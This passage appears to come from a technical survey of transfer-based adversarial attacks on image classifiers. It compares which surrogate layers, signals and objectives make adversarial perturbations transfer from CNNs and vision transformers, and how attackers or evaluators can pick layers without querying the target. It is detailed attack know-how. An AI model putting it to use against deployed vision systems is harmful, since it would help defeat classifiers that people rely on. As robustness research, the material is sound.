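Some attack designers already treat convolutional networks and transformers differently. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine surrogates of both kinds. They enlarge the gradient in the middle third of a convolutional network's layers, but in transformers they adjust it channel by channel, regardless of depth. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) describes training a ResNet-50 surrogate to match the last-layer features of a ViT-B, because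 intermediate features differ too much between models.

Zou and colleagues also replaced the parts of 1,000 images that mattered most to a ResNet-18 with random noise. This lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks by up to 30% and that of transformers by at most 10%. They conclude that the two families rely on different parts of an image. However, transformers may simply be more robust to missing patches.

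### Phases in place of stages

Vision transformers are more uniform than ResNets, but not completely uniform. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the similarity maps of many vision transformers divide into phases, which are runs of consecutive, closely related layers. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) reports the same for the image encoders of vision-language models. An attacker could use phases in place of ResNet stages, but can't tell from the layout where they begin and has to measure them in each network.

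Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation*, chose their layers based on a side effect of attention that their attack exploits. Attention tends to make tokens more alike because each output is a weighted average of the tokens' values. For example, if two tokens have the values 0 and 4, and each new value is three quarters of its own plus one quarter of the other's, the values become 1 and 3, which halves the difference. Skip connections counteract this by adding the original tokens back, but tokens in the middle-to-late layers still grow similar.

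The attack speeds this up. Let z be the table of tokens at one layer, with one row per token, and let z₀ be the average token. The diversity of the layer is

$$r(z) = \lVert z - \mathbf{1} z_0^\top \rVert_F$$

which is zero when all tokens are identical. The attacker changes the image so as to shrink r at several layers at once, and needs no label. The objective uses the normalised activations between the attention step and the MLP, not the block output.

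To choose the layers, Gao, Zhou and colleagues computed CKA on 50 images for DeiT-B-Distilled, a transformer with the layout of ViT-Base, and saw three phases. They rejected the first because its features don't yet contain enough information to classify the image, and the last because its features are too specific to the model. This is the usual argument for the middle, applied to phases. Their numbering starts at 0, which gives these ranges:

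| Surrogate | Layers attacked | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Common 12-block transformers | 5–9 | 0.50–0.83 |
| CaiT-S (24 blocks) | 17–20 | 0.75–0.88 |
| ViT-L (24 blocks) | 5–12 | 0.25–0.54 |

They made an exception to their rule for ViT-L, choosing earlier layers because they considered the features in its second phase too model-specific. However, a similarity map of a single network can't show whether its features are model-specific. The CKA scores are also probably too high, because they were computed with the standard formula on only 50 images.

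With ViT-L as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the attack fooled seven other transformers about 55% of the time, compared with 41% for a momentum attack on the class scores. On two ResNets, it succeeded about 34% of the time, compared with 30% for the momentum attack. The gain was largest on two networks that use plain MLPs instead of attention, from 44% to 66%. Gao, Zhou and colleagues did not test each layer separately, so their results show that a middle-to-late range works but not whether it is the best choice.

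### Queries, keys, values and block outputs

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) includes a layer sweep. Its attack, dSVA, trains a generator, a network that turns any clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. Training minimizes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's features for the two images at one layer. The surrogates are two versions of ViT-B/16 trained without labels, DINO and MAE, and the perturbation budget is 10/255.

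The attention step offers three sets of activations besides the block output. A block computes a query, a key and a value for each token by multiplying the token by learned weights. With these in tables Q, K and V, the step computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad Z = AV$$

where D is the width. The entries of A determine how much each token draws on every other, and Z is the result.

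The generator transferred worst when it attacked the block output, especially with MAE. Keys worked best with DINO, though by a smaller margin, and queries worked best with MAE. One proposed reason is that keys and queries are less noisy. But queries, keys and values in one block are linear functions of the previous block's output, so the key at layer 10 contains no information that the output of layer 9 lacks. The advantage of keys and queries therefore probably comes from how much weight the linear map gives each direction in the cosine similarity.

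The sweep covered layers 1 to 11. Average transfer tended to rise with depth for both surrogates and fell at layer 11, the last one. Since ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, the numbering evidently starts at 0, so the best layer, 10, is the eleventh block, at a relative depth of 0.92. That is much deeper than the match between ResNets and transformers would suggest, even though half of the twelve target models were convolutional networks. Transfer to those six could still peak at an earlier layer, since the average covers all twelve targets.

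The MAE result also differs from that of Zheng and colleagues, who found blocks 1 to 3 of MAE easiest to disturb and fooled fine-tuned copies of it by attacking shallow layers. A fine-tuned copy inherits the surrogate's early layers, while the targets here had different architectures and inherited none of its layers. Success against fine-tuned copies was therefore a poor guide to success against unrelated models.

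The table shows how often the attacks fooled the target models, averaged by model family from the full results. It omits one of the twelve targets, an MLP network. CDA and BIA are earlier attacks that also train generators, CDA using the class scores and BIA using a hidden layer.

| Attack | Surrogate | Six convolutional targets | Five transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, class scores | ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 43.1% | 42.9% |
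| CDA, class scores | ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| BIA, hidden layer | ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| dSVA, keys | DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% |
| dSVA, queries | MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% |
| dSVA, both surrogates | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% |

On convolutional surrogates, attacking a well-chosen hidden layer nearly always beat attacking the class scores. In this comparison, CDA, which attacks class scores, beat both single-surrogate versions of dSVA on both families, and dSVA matched it on transformers only after adding a second surrogate. BIA did very badly, perhaps because its method was developed on convolutional surrogates. The comparison confounds objective with pretraining, since DINO and MAE have no class scores to attack. dSVA did worse with the ViT trained on labels than with either DINO or MAE, so a hidden layer may be a good target mainly in transformers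 trained without labels.

### Changing the gradient at different depths

Other attacks keep the objective on the class scores and change what happens to the gradient on its way back through the blocks. Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, call their version adaptive token tuning. In each block, they find the token with the largest gradient, which they suspect of causing overfitting to the surrogate, and multiply its gradient by

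$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_l/\Phi_{l+1}}\right)$$

where Φₗ is the variance of the token gradients at layer l, γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01. The second term is supposed to adapt the correction to the layer, but λ is so small that it does little. If the variance at one layer is four times that of the next, the factor is 0.49 instead of 0.50.

Ming and colleagues use a cruder rule that depends more clearly on depth. They stop the gradient from flowing back through the attention maps in deep layers and scale it down in shallow ones. Citing Yosinski and colleagues, they argue that attention is generic in shallow layers and specific to the model in deep ones.

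They tested the rule by varying how many layers they cut off. In a separate experiment, they corrected the gradient in only one component of the block: the attention maps, the queries, keys and values, or the MLP. The table compares the two experiments. The second column gives an upper limit on how much average success changed with the number of layers, read from the range of each plot. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst single component.

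| Surrogate | Number of layers cut off | Component, transformer targets | Component, convolutional targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | 3.8 points |
| PiT-B | 0.6 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Visformer-S | 1.0 | 11.4 | 5.2 |

The choice of component mattered more than the number of layers for all four surrogates, and at least five times as much for all but ViT-B/16. Attention maps were the best component for ViT-B/16 and PiT-B, while the MLP was best for CaiT by a small margin. These results are the most direct evidence that the internal signal matters more than depth, though they concern which gradients to correct, not which layer to disturb.

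Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, change the forward pass instead. They multiply the attention maps of selected blocks by random numbers, so that the attack can't rely on the surrogate's exact pattern of attention. The blocks that worked best were scattered over the whole depth:

| Surrogate | Blocks altered (counting from 0) |
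|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0, 1, 4, 9, 11 |
| DeiT-B | 0, 1, 5, 10, 11 |
| CaiT-S | 2, 14, 25 |
| PiT-Tiny | 1, 6, 11 |

ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same layout, and their lists of five blocks are nearly identical. Both include the first two blocks and the last one, which could be a real regularity. But it is easy to read too much into this, because there are 792 ways to pick five blocks out of twelve and many of them probably work about equally well. The lists give no evidence that the middle blocks are special.

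### Swin, PiT and Visformer

Some vision transformers lower their resolution with depth. Swin does this in stages and computes attention within small windows, which it shifts between blocks. PiT puts pooling layers between groups of blocks, and Visformer combines convolutions with attention. All three have stage boundaries, so their relative depth is more comparable to that of a ResNet. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that Swin also has no class token, unlike ViT and PiT. An attack that targets the class token therefore can't run on Swin unchanged.

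In the results of Ming and colleagues, the staged designs lie between plain transformers and convolutional networks. The next table gives the average success rate of adaptive token tuning on their targets, grouped by design, with a budget of 16/255. The plain targets are ViT-B/16, DeiT-B, CaiT, TNT and ConViT, and the staged ones are PiT-B, Visformer and LeViT. The averages exclude each surrogate's success on itself.

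| Surrogate | Plain transformers | Staged or hybrid transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (plain) | 88.5% | 62.7% | 49.8% |
| CaiT-S/24 (plain) | 97.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| PiT-B (staged) | 84.0% | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Visformer-S (hybrid) | 63.4% | 75.9% | 77.1% |

Attacks from the two plain surrogates worked best on plain transformers and worst on convolutional networks. The order was reversed for attacks from Visformer. The groups are small, with only two staged targets in the lower rows, but the trend is consistent across the table.

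Visformer also resembles a convolutional network as a target. In the dSVA comparison, a CDA generator trained on ResNet-152 fooled Visformer 39.0% of the time and LeViT, another hybrid, 35.9%, but Swin only 11.8% and PiT 5.9%. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) likewise reports that ViT-B/16 and PiT-B resist targeted attacks much better than Visformer. MaxViT also combines convolutions with attention, but the CDA generator fooled it only 7.8% of the time, so having convolutions isn't sufficient to make a model resemble a convolutional network as a target.

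The papers on these attacks don't report a sweep of feature-level objectives on Swin, PiT or Visformer. The closest is the test of how many layers to cut off, in which Visformer was the only surrogate that did best when no layers were cut. Ming and colleagues attribute this to Visformer having few layers. A stage boundary is a reasonable place to start when attacking a hybrid like Visformer, as with a ResNet, but this suggestion is extrapolated from how well attacks transfer between families.

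### How sharp the peak is

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attack the end of the network, where the dSVA curve falls. Their attack minimises the cosine similarity between the features that a pretrained transformer outputs for the clean and perturbed images.

Transfer between 18 pretrained transformers was moderate at best and followed no clear pattern, although it was more likely between models of different sizes with the same pretraining method. These results cover only one depth, so they can't show whether an earlier layer would do better. Fine-tuned copies of the surrogate resisted the attack only if the fine-tuning had changed all the weights. The attack cut accuracy to 0.2% for DINOv2 and 10.4% for a copy fine-tuned with LoRA, but a fully fine-tuned copy still classified 92.4% of the images correctly.

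The fully fine-tuned copy was much harder to fool than the fine-tuned copies of Zheng and colleagues, and perturbation size may explain much of the difference. Pulfer and colleagues aimed for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which means that

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}} = \frac{255}{10^{40/20}} = 2.55$$

so the typical change to a pixel value was about 2.6 on a scale of 255. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10.

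The choice of tokens also affected the attack. With DINOv2 ViT-B, disturbing only the class token lowered classification accuracy from 97.0% to 11.8%, while disturbing only the patch tokens lowered it to 0.0%. For segmentation, which labels every region of the image, the score fell from 80.8 to 23.5 with the class token disturbed and to 7.5 with the patch tokens disturbed. These results are for the surrogate itself, not for transfer to another network.

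Attacks on transformers trained without labels probably work best at a late layer. In the dSVA results, success rises over most of the network and falls only at the last block, so choosing the block just before the best one should reduce success only slightly, and choosing a middle layer should reduce it more. This evidence comes from one generator-based attack on two sets of weights. For transformers trained on labels, the feature-diversity attack works at a range of middle-to-late layers, but its results don't identify the best one.

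The evidence that the choice of internal signal matters more than the choice of block is somewhat better, because it comes from two quite different attacks. But dSVA compared queries, keys, values and block outputs only at layer 10, and each might have its own best depth. Testing all four at all 12 blocks of one surrogate would mean training 48 generators. At the roughly four hours per generator reported for dSVA, this would take about eight days on a single consumer GPU.

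## How the attack objective moves the best layer

DenseNet-121's best layer ranged from a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.97 across attacks that computed their objective at the hidden layer they disturbed. Other attacks compute the objective from the class scores and use a hidden layer only to interfere with the surrogate's computation during optimisation. With one of these, the best layer of a convolutional network is the first. The best layer therefore depends on both the surrogate and the objective, and a depth that suits one attack may be a bad choice for another on the same network.

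### Noise in a hidden layer

The clearest counterexample to the advice to attack the middle comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation*. They run an ordinary momentum attack on the class scores but add random noise η to the activations at one layer. If F_l is the network up to layer l and g is the rest, the attack solves

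$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(g(F_l(x') + \eta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise changes at each of the ten steps, and momentum carries the earlier gradients forward. The final perturbation therefore reflects ten slightly different versions of the surrogate and is less likely to overfit to any one of them.

The noise was tested at different depths in eight surrogate networks, using 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The percentages below are untargeted success rates, averaged over the other seven networks.

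| Surrogate | Best place for the noise | Momentum attack alone | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | first convolution | 55.57% | 61.87% |
| DenseNet-121 | first convolution | 57.71% | 68.44% |
| VGG-19 | first convolution | 44.06% | 55.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | first convolution | 51.84% | 59.19% |
| Visformer-S | first block of the third stage | 63.79% | 71.06% |
| PiT-B | first block of the second stage | 57.70% | 63.00% |
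| Swin-B | first block | 43.27% | 54.16% |
| ViT-B/16 | block 5 | 45.19% | 47.94% |

Wang, Yao and colleagues conclude that seven of the eight models do best with noise in a shallow layer. They count ViT-B/16 among the seven, although its best block, block 5, is close to the middle of its twelve blocks. The curve for ViT-B/16 is also nearly flat, so its best block is weak evidence. The paper gives two success rates for what appears to be the same ViT-B/16 setting, 47.94% and 52.74%, and they differ by more than the gain from adding noise.

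### Why early noise resembles a varied input

Many transfer attacks reduce overfitting by altering the image at every step, for example by resizing it at random. Noise in the first convolution has a similar effect, which is easy to see because that layer is linear. If W stands for its filters, then noise ζ in the image changes the layer's output by Wζ:

$$F_1(x + \zeta) = F_1(x) + W\zeta$$

Setting η = Wζ reproduces this exactly, so feature noise can do anything here that image noise can. It can also do more, because ResNet-50's first convolution turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 activations, and changes to the image can reach at most 19% of those dimensions. This fits Wang, Yao and colleagues' argument that shallow layers keep edges and textures in many separate channels, and that noise there works like input augmentation on all channels at once. Over all eight surrogates, their attack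 averaged 59.96%, compared with 50.05% for random resizing and padding.

The gradient gives another reason to expect early layers to do well:

$$\nabla_{x'} L = \left(\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla (L \circ g)\big(F_l(x')+\eta\big)$$

The noise enters only the right-hand factor, which covers the layers above l. Noise in the first layer therefore varies the gradient of nearly the whole network, whereas noise near the output varies only the gradient of the last few layers, and the quirks of the lower layers affect every step in the same way. The objective also contains the class scores, as in the decay attack of Li and colleagues, so an early layer still influences the class.

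However, the sweep is weaker evidence about depth than it looks. The best of the six positions tested in ResNet-50 was the first convolution, and the worst was the max-pooling step, at 46.57%, well below the momentum attack without noise. Only normalisation and a ReLU lie between the two, so a difference in how widely networks share the features can hardly explain the 15.3-point gap. The size of the noise is a more likely cause. Wang, Yao and colleagues used one σ for all layers of a network and tuned it at the layer they finally chose. The same σ can be mild at one layer and destructive at the next, because layers differ in scale. A fair sweep would tune the noise separately at each depth.

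### Deep perturbations for a chosen class

Feature tuning mixup also keeps its loss at the output and interferes with hidden layers, but it does so only in deep ones. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, designed it for targeted attacks. With y_c as the chosen class and Δz as the changes to the activations, the problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; \max_{\Delta z} \; L\big(F(x'; \Delta z),\, y_c\big)$$

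The attacker changes the image so that the surrogate assigns it to the chosen class, while Δz, a set of changes to the activations, is trained to prevent this. Each change in Δz is limited to 1% of the size of the activations. In a random tenth of the layers, the method also mixes in activations from an unrelated clean image. An image that is still assigned to the chosen class under this interference is less likely to depend on details of the surrogate.

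Most of the benefit comes from the clean activations, which an earlier method, clean feature mixup, already used. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and 300 steps, a baseline with random resizing reached the chosen class 49.4% of the time, averaged over ten convolutional networks including ResNet-50 itself. Clean feature mixup raised this to 74.6%, and the learned changes raised it to 77.4%. On five transformers, the rates were 5.7%, 21.8% and 26.7%, respectively.

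Liang and colleagues perturb only layers whose feature maps are at most 1/16 of the image's size, which in ResNet-50 means the last two stages. Following clean feature mixup, they reason that low-level features already vary a lot when the attack resizes the image, so perturbing them as well could disturb the surrogate too much. This helps explain the disagreement with feature augmentation, since an attack that resizes its input at every step already has the kind of variety that noise in the first layer provides.

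Too much interference ruins the attack. When the method updated all the selected layers at every step and mixed in clean activations, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean images correctly and the attack almost never succeeded. Liang and colleagues did not compare shallow layers with deep ones, so their results show that deep perturbations work, but not that they work best. The resolution rule also doesn't help choose layers in a plain transformer such as ViT-B/16, because every block works at 1/16 of the image's size. For that model, Liang and colleagues perturb the fully connected layers at all depths.

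Targeted attacks seem to overfit to the surrogate in its deep layers. *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that perturbations focus too heavily on the surrogate's features for the target class in these layers. Its method drops some of those features during the attack so that the perturbation can't rely on a narrow subset of them.

### Causing an error and choosing the class

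An untargeted attack can work just by damaging the original image's features, but a targeted attack also needs information about the target class. Many hidden-layer objectives can't provide it. Liang and colleagues point out that attacks based on feature importance use the true label to identify important neurons, and that ILA needs an existing adversarial image as a guide. The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) gets this information from detectors, which the attacker has to train on labelled images.

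Inkawhich and colleagues extended FDA to several layers by summing the single-layer objectives with equal weights. The next table shows the effect of each added layer. In each cell, the first number is the share of images that the target model misclassified, and the second is the share it put in the attacker's chosen class. The number in brackets is the second divided by the first, which measures the attacker's control over the error.

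| Layers attacked | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% / 19.4% (21%) | 91.8% / 20.4% (22%) |
| 2 | 93.1% / 28.4% (31%) | 95.1% / 22.3% (23%) |
| 3 | 94.1% / 31.0% (33%) | 95.1% / 22.2% (23%) |
| 4 | 94.2% / 38.1% (40%) | 92.9% / 43.7% (47%) |
| 5 | 94.2% / 38.6% (41%) | 93.8% / 44.4% (47%) |
| 5 and the class scores | 90.9% / 57.9% (64%) | 92.2% / 50.1% (54%) |

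Attacking one good layer is enough to cause errors. Adding four more raises the error rate by only two to four points but doubles the targeted success rate. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate, nearly all of the targeted gain comes from adding the fourth layer, the deepest in the set, which also slightly lowers the overall error rate. The layer added second, which is earlier in the network than the starting layer, raises the error rate for both surrogates. It barely improves targeted success with DenseNet-121 but does improve it with ResNet-50, so layers don't divide cleanly into those that cause errors and those that control the class.

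Measurements of the networks' activations support this reading. A single-layer attack made intermediate activations strongly resemble the chosen class, but the resemblance dropped sharply in the last few layers of both surrogate and target. Adding the class scores to the objective restored the resemblance.

The class scores help only if the two networks have learned the same classes. Inkawhich and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet to attack a DenseNet-121 trained on 15 broad categories. Adding the class scores to the objective, which was the best choice in the table above, lowered the five-layer attack's rate of reaching the chosen category from 45.5% to 36.3%. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' decision boundaries differ too much for the surrogate's to be relevant.

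### One shallow step and nine middle ones

An attack can target several layers in sequence instead of adding up their objectives. *SMP-Attack* (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025), an untargeted method, takes one step on the surrogate's first layer, then nine on a middle layer. It weights each neuron by its importance to the class, averaged over copies of the image with irregular patches removed. The two layers are the first and seventh convolutions in VGG-16, and the ends of the first and second stages in ResNet-50.

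Attacking the first layer helps here only if it is done briefly. *SMP-Attack* compared six ways to divide ten steps among shallow, middle and deep layers, with VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogates. One shallow step followed by nine middle ones gave the best transfer. A second shallow step made the attack somewhat worse, and two steps on a deep layer led to overfitting. Optimising the shallow and middle objectives together, or alternating between them, was also worse than this sequence.

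Feature augmentation, in contrast, added its noise at the first convolution of VGG-19 at every step, and no other depth did better. SMP-Attack's objective stops at its chosen layer, so each step relies on fixed importance weights to determine what matters for the class. Feature augmentation passes the noisy activations through the rest of the network, so each step recomputes what matters for the class.

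The gain from the sequence is harder to isolate. Yang and colleagues' SMP-Attack reduces to RPA, a single-layer attack, if it uses regular patches and one layer throughout. With ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, SMP-Attack beat RPA by 2.6 to 5.7 points against convolutional networks and by 3.8 to 6.6 points against transformers. The two attacks also differ in their patches, so only part of the improvement comes from the extra layer. In a better test, adding only the two-stage schedule to four existing feature-level attacks improved transfer for all four. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, however, the full SMP-Attack beat the best rival on convolutional targets by only 0.1 points, 71.1% to 71.0%.

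### Generators that attack one layer

An attacker who trains a generator may also have to choose a surrogate layer. LTP, like BIA, pushes clean and adversarial activations apart at one middle layer. The LTP paper recommends layer 18 of VGG-16, which in the usual numbering is the first convolution of the fourth stage, at a relative depth of 0.5.

An objective that covers a whole layer may disturb only a small part of it. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, measured how far LTP moved each of the 512 channels (which they call neurons) at layer 18. One channel moved a lot, a handful moved moderately, and 424 (83%) hardly changed. The eight most disturbed channels all responded to similar circular textures, and the adversarial images were covered in the same texture whatever the original picture showed.

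LTP's loss probably encourages this, because it maximises the squared distance between activations, which sums the squared shift of every channel. Moving one channel by 10 adds 100 to the loss, whereas moving ten channels by 3 each adds 90, even though the total movement is three times as large. A generator with a limited budget therefore does well by finding a few channels that are easy to excite. If so, comparing two layers with this loss mostly compares their most excitable channels, and the layer that gives the better attack does not necessarily share more features with the target.

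Nakka and Alahi trained a separate generator for each of the 512 channels, using about 3% of the training images. They ranked the generators by how well their attacks transferred to another network, DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 fully. The top-ranked generator changed the predictions of 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for LTP and 60.9% for CDA, which attacks the class scores. On seven transformers it reached 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method. On convolutional targets, choosing the right channel within a fixed layer gained about as much as moving the objective from the class scores to that layer. The first round of training takes 15 minutes per generator, or more than five days if they are trained one after another. They tested only layer 18, so the best channels could be at another depth.

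These percentages are fooling rates, which count every change of label as a success, even when the attack happens to correct the target's mistake on the clean image.

### The generator's own layers

A generator is itself a deep network, so "early layer" can mean an early layer of the surrogate or of the generator. The surrogate's early layers process the finished adversarial image, whereas the generator's early layers transform the clean image while the perturbation is being formed and play no part in classification.

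Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, a paper for ICLR 2026, work on the generator's layers and leave the objective at the surrogate's layer unchanged. They divided the six residual blocks in the middle of the generator into early, mid and late groups and measured how well each group's activations overlapped with the outline of the main object. For BIA, the overlap fell from 36.2% in the early group to 30.2% in the late one, and all five other generators they tested showed a similar drop.

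Their remedy is to train the generator alongside a teacher, a copy whose weights are a running average of the generator's own. Averaging smooths out noise, so the teacher's features keep the shape of the object better. The loss is

$$\cos\big(F_k(x), F_k(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{early}} w_i \Big[\tau - \cos\big(s_i, t_i\big)\Big]_+$$

where k is the attacked layer of the surrogate, and s_i and t_i are the activations of generator and teacher at the generator's block i. The first term drives the clean and adversarial images apart in the surrogate. The second is zero as long as the generator stays close enough to its teacher, and grows when their similarity falls below the threshold τ.

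Jeong and colleagues argue that generators transfer better when their overlap varies less from block to block. Their method reduced this variation in five of the six generators but increased it in LTP, from 2.59 to 2.98. The evidence that lower variation improves transfer is mostly a correlation across a few methods that differ in other ways. The gains outside classification were also small. On two segmentation networks, BIA lowered the average score by 49 points, and adding the method lowered it by another 1.35. These results don't help an attacker choose which layer of the surrogate to attack.

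### Best depth by objective

The next table groups the results by the attacker's goal. All relative depths refer to the surrogate. Entries that list a single layer for a generator or for feature tuning mixup also indicate whether anyone compared it with other depths.

| Objective | Surrogate family | Best depth |
|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | | |
| Class scores, noise at one layer | VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121 | first convolution |
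| Class scores, noise at one layer | ViT-B/16 | block 5 of 12, on a nearly flat curve |
| Class scores, noise at one layer | Visformer-S / PiT-B / Swin-B | start of the third / second / first stage |
| Class scores, change at one layer shrunk | ResNet-50 | anywhere from the initial layers to block 10 of 16 |
| Neuron attribution | Inception-v3 | 0 to 0.09 |
| ILA, guided by I-FGSM | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | end of the third stage |
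| Neuron importance, two layers in sequence | VGG-16 | first convolution for one step, then 0.44 |
| Generator, distance at one layer | VGG-16 | 0.50, recommended by LTP; NAT did not compare depths |
| Generator, similarity of keys or queries | ViT-B/16 trained without labels | 0.92 |
| **Targeted** | | |
| Class detector at one layer | VGG-19, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Class detectors at five layers | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | third stage, combined with earlier and later layers |
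| Statistic alignment, random class | VGG-19, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| Statistic alignment, runner-up class | VGG-19, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| Class scores, learned changes in deep layers | ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | layers at 1/16 of the image's size or below; depths not compared |

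## Choosing a layer without access to the target

The best layer depends on the surrogate's weights and the attack's objective, so an attacker has to choose a layer for each combination without trying images on the target. To learn what a real attacker would achieve, someone measuring a classifier's robustness to transferred attacks has to choose the layer the same way. They could test every layer on the target, but the best result would only show how much damage an attacker does after guessing the layer correctly.

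### The disturbance-peak rule

Huang and colleagues gave ILA a rule that needs only the surrogate. Start with images x′ from a baseline attack such as I-FGSM and run ILA separately at every candidate layer l, which turns each x′ into a new image x″ₗ. Then, at every depth m, divide the size of the change that x″ₗ causes by the size of the change that x′ caused:

$$r_l(m) = \frac{\lVert F_m(x''_l) - F_m(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert F_m(x') - F_m(x)\rVert_2}$$

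Each attacked layer gives one curve over depth m. A peak means that ILA increased the disturbance at that depth far more than at others, so the baseline attack had not made it as large as it could be there. The rule is to attack the latest layer whose curve has a peak.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on four CIFAR-10 networks, using each as the surrogate to attack the other three. The table gives the targets' average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. I-FGSM ran for 20 steps, and ILA ran for ten steps after ten steps of I-FGSM.

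| Surrogate | Layer chosen by the rule | I-FGSM | ILA, rule's layer | ILA, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | end of the third stage | 49.6% | 30.3% | same layer |
| SENet-18 | end of the third stage | 41.1% | 28.5% | same layer |
| DenseNet-121 | transition after the third dense block | 45.3% | 27.1% | same layer |
| GoogLeNet | layer 9, the eighth of nine Inception modules | 53.5% | 31.9% | 30.9% (layer 3) |

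For GoogLeNet the rule is far off in depth, since layer 3 is the pooling step after the second module, but this weakens the attack only slightly. Accuracy is 34.0% instead of 32.7% on ResNet-18, and the difference is also 1.3 points on SENet-18 and 0.6 points on DenseNet-121.

The paper's other tables repeat the test with five more baseline attacks. Across all six baselines and twelve surrogate–target pairs, the rule selected the best layer in 53 of 72 cases. The selected layer can change with the baseline, so an attacker has to redraw the curves for each one. With single-step FGSM, for example, the rule switches to the class scores for ResNet-18 and SENet-18. The largest loss was 7.3 percentage points, for GoogLeNet attacking DenseNet-121 with the Carlini–Wagner attack as baseline. The accuracies for that baseline are all multiples of 1/96, which suggests a test on 96 images, so the loss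 would be seven images.

These results are good, but Huang and colleagues proposed the rule after noticing the pattern in these four networks' curves, so the tables show how well it fits the networks it was based on. They also judge peaks by eye. A numerical criterion, such as requiring r_l(l) to exceed its neighbours by some margin, would add a setting to tune.

The rule takes little compute because it needs only one short attack per layer and no second network. It may not give a clear answer on a plain vision transformer, where neighbouring blocks share most of their running sum, so the curves could be too smooth to have a distinct last peak. Huang and colleagues did not include a transformer.

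### Sweeping against held-out models

An attacker with a second network can use it as a stand-in for the target. Inkawhich and colleagues call this a sandbox. Using set-aside validation images, they searched for the best layers of ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 as the stand-in, and vice versa. They then used those layers to attack networks not used in the search.

Attacking five layers instead of one multiplied targeted success by 2.0 and 2.2 on the two pairs used for the search, and by a similar 1.7 to 2.3 on the six other pairs. If the search had merely found layers that suited the stand-in, the gain would have been clearly smaller on those six pairs.

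The attacker could instead use the spare network as a second surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues compared their single-surrogate attack with momentum attacks on the class scores of up to five networks at once, and the single-surrogate attack did much better in almost all cases. The ensemble improved most when it gained a network from the target's family. For targeted attacks, a spare network therefore seems more useful for choosing layers than for adding another set of class scores, unless it comes from the target's family.

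Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, used held-out selection for part of a benchmark of more than 30 attacks. That part covers more than ten attacks that change the surrogate's gradient computation or its training, including feature-level attacks. For each surrogate, they tuned the settings of these attacks on 500 images kept out of the test set, using a fixed group of well-known models as targets. When they repeated the tests on 15 models not used for tuning, their conclusions stayed the same except for which attack came first. This is reassuring about held-out selection in general, although the settings covered much more than the layer.

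To imitate an attacker without access to the target, an evaluator should choose the layer using neither the image being attacked nor the target model. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) leaves out only the image when it chooses the number of attack steps. It uses leave-one-out validation because a momentum attack transferred best at an intermediate step, so comparing methods at their last step would be unfair. Each image gets a step count chosen on all the other images, which removes luck with individual images but still uses the target.

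A sweep over the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 with 500 images and ten steps takes 80,000 gradient computations, a small fraction of one pass through ImageNet's training set. Its main weakness is the assumption that the best layer hardly depends on the target, since the evidence for this comes from pairs of convolutional networks. A ResNet layer resembles a much earlier layer of a transformer, so a layer of ViT-Base that works well against a convolutional stand-in for the target could be the wrong one against another transformer. The held-out set should therefore include both convolutional networks and transformers.

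### Detectors, copied layers and several layers at once

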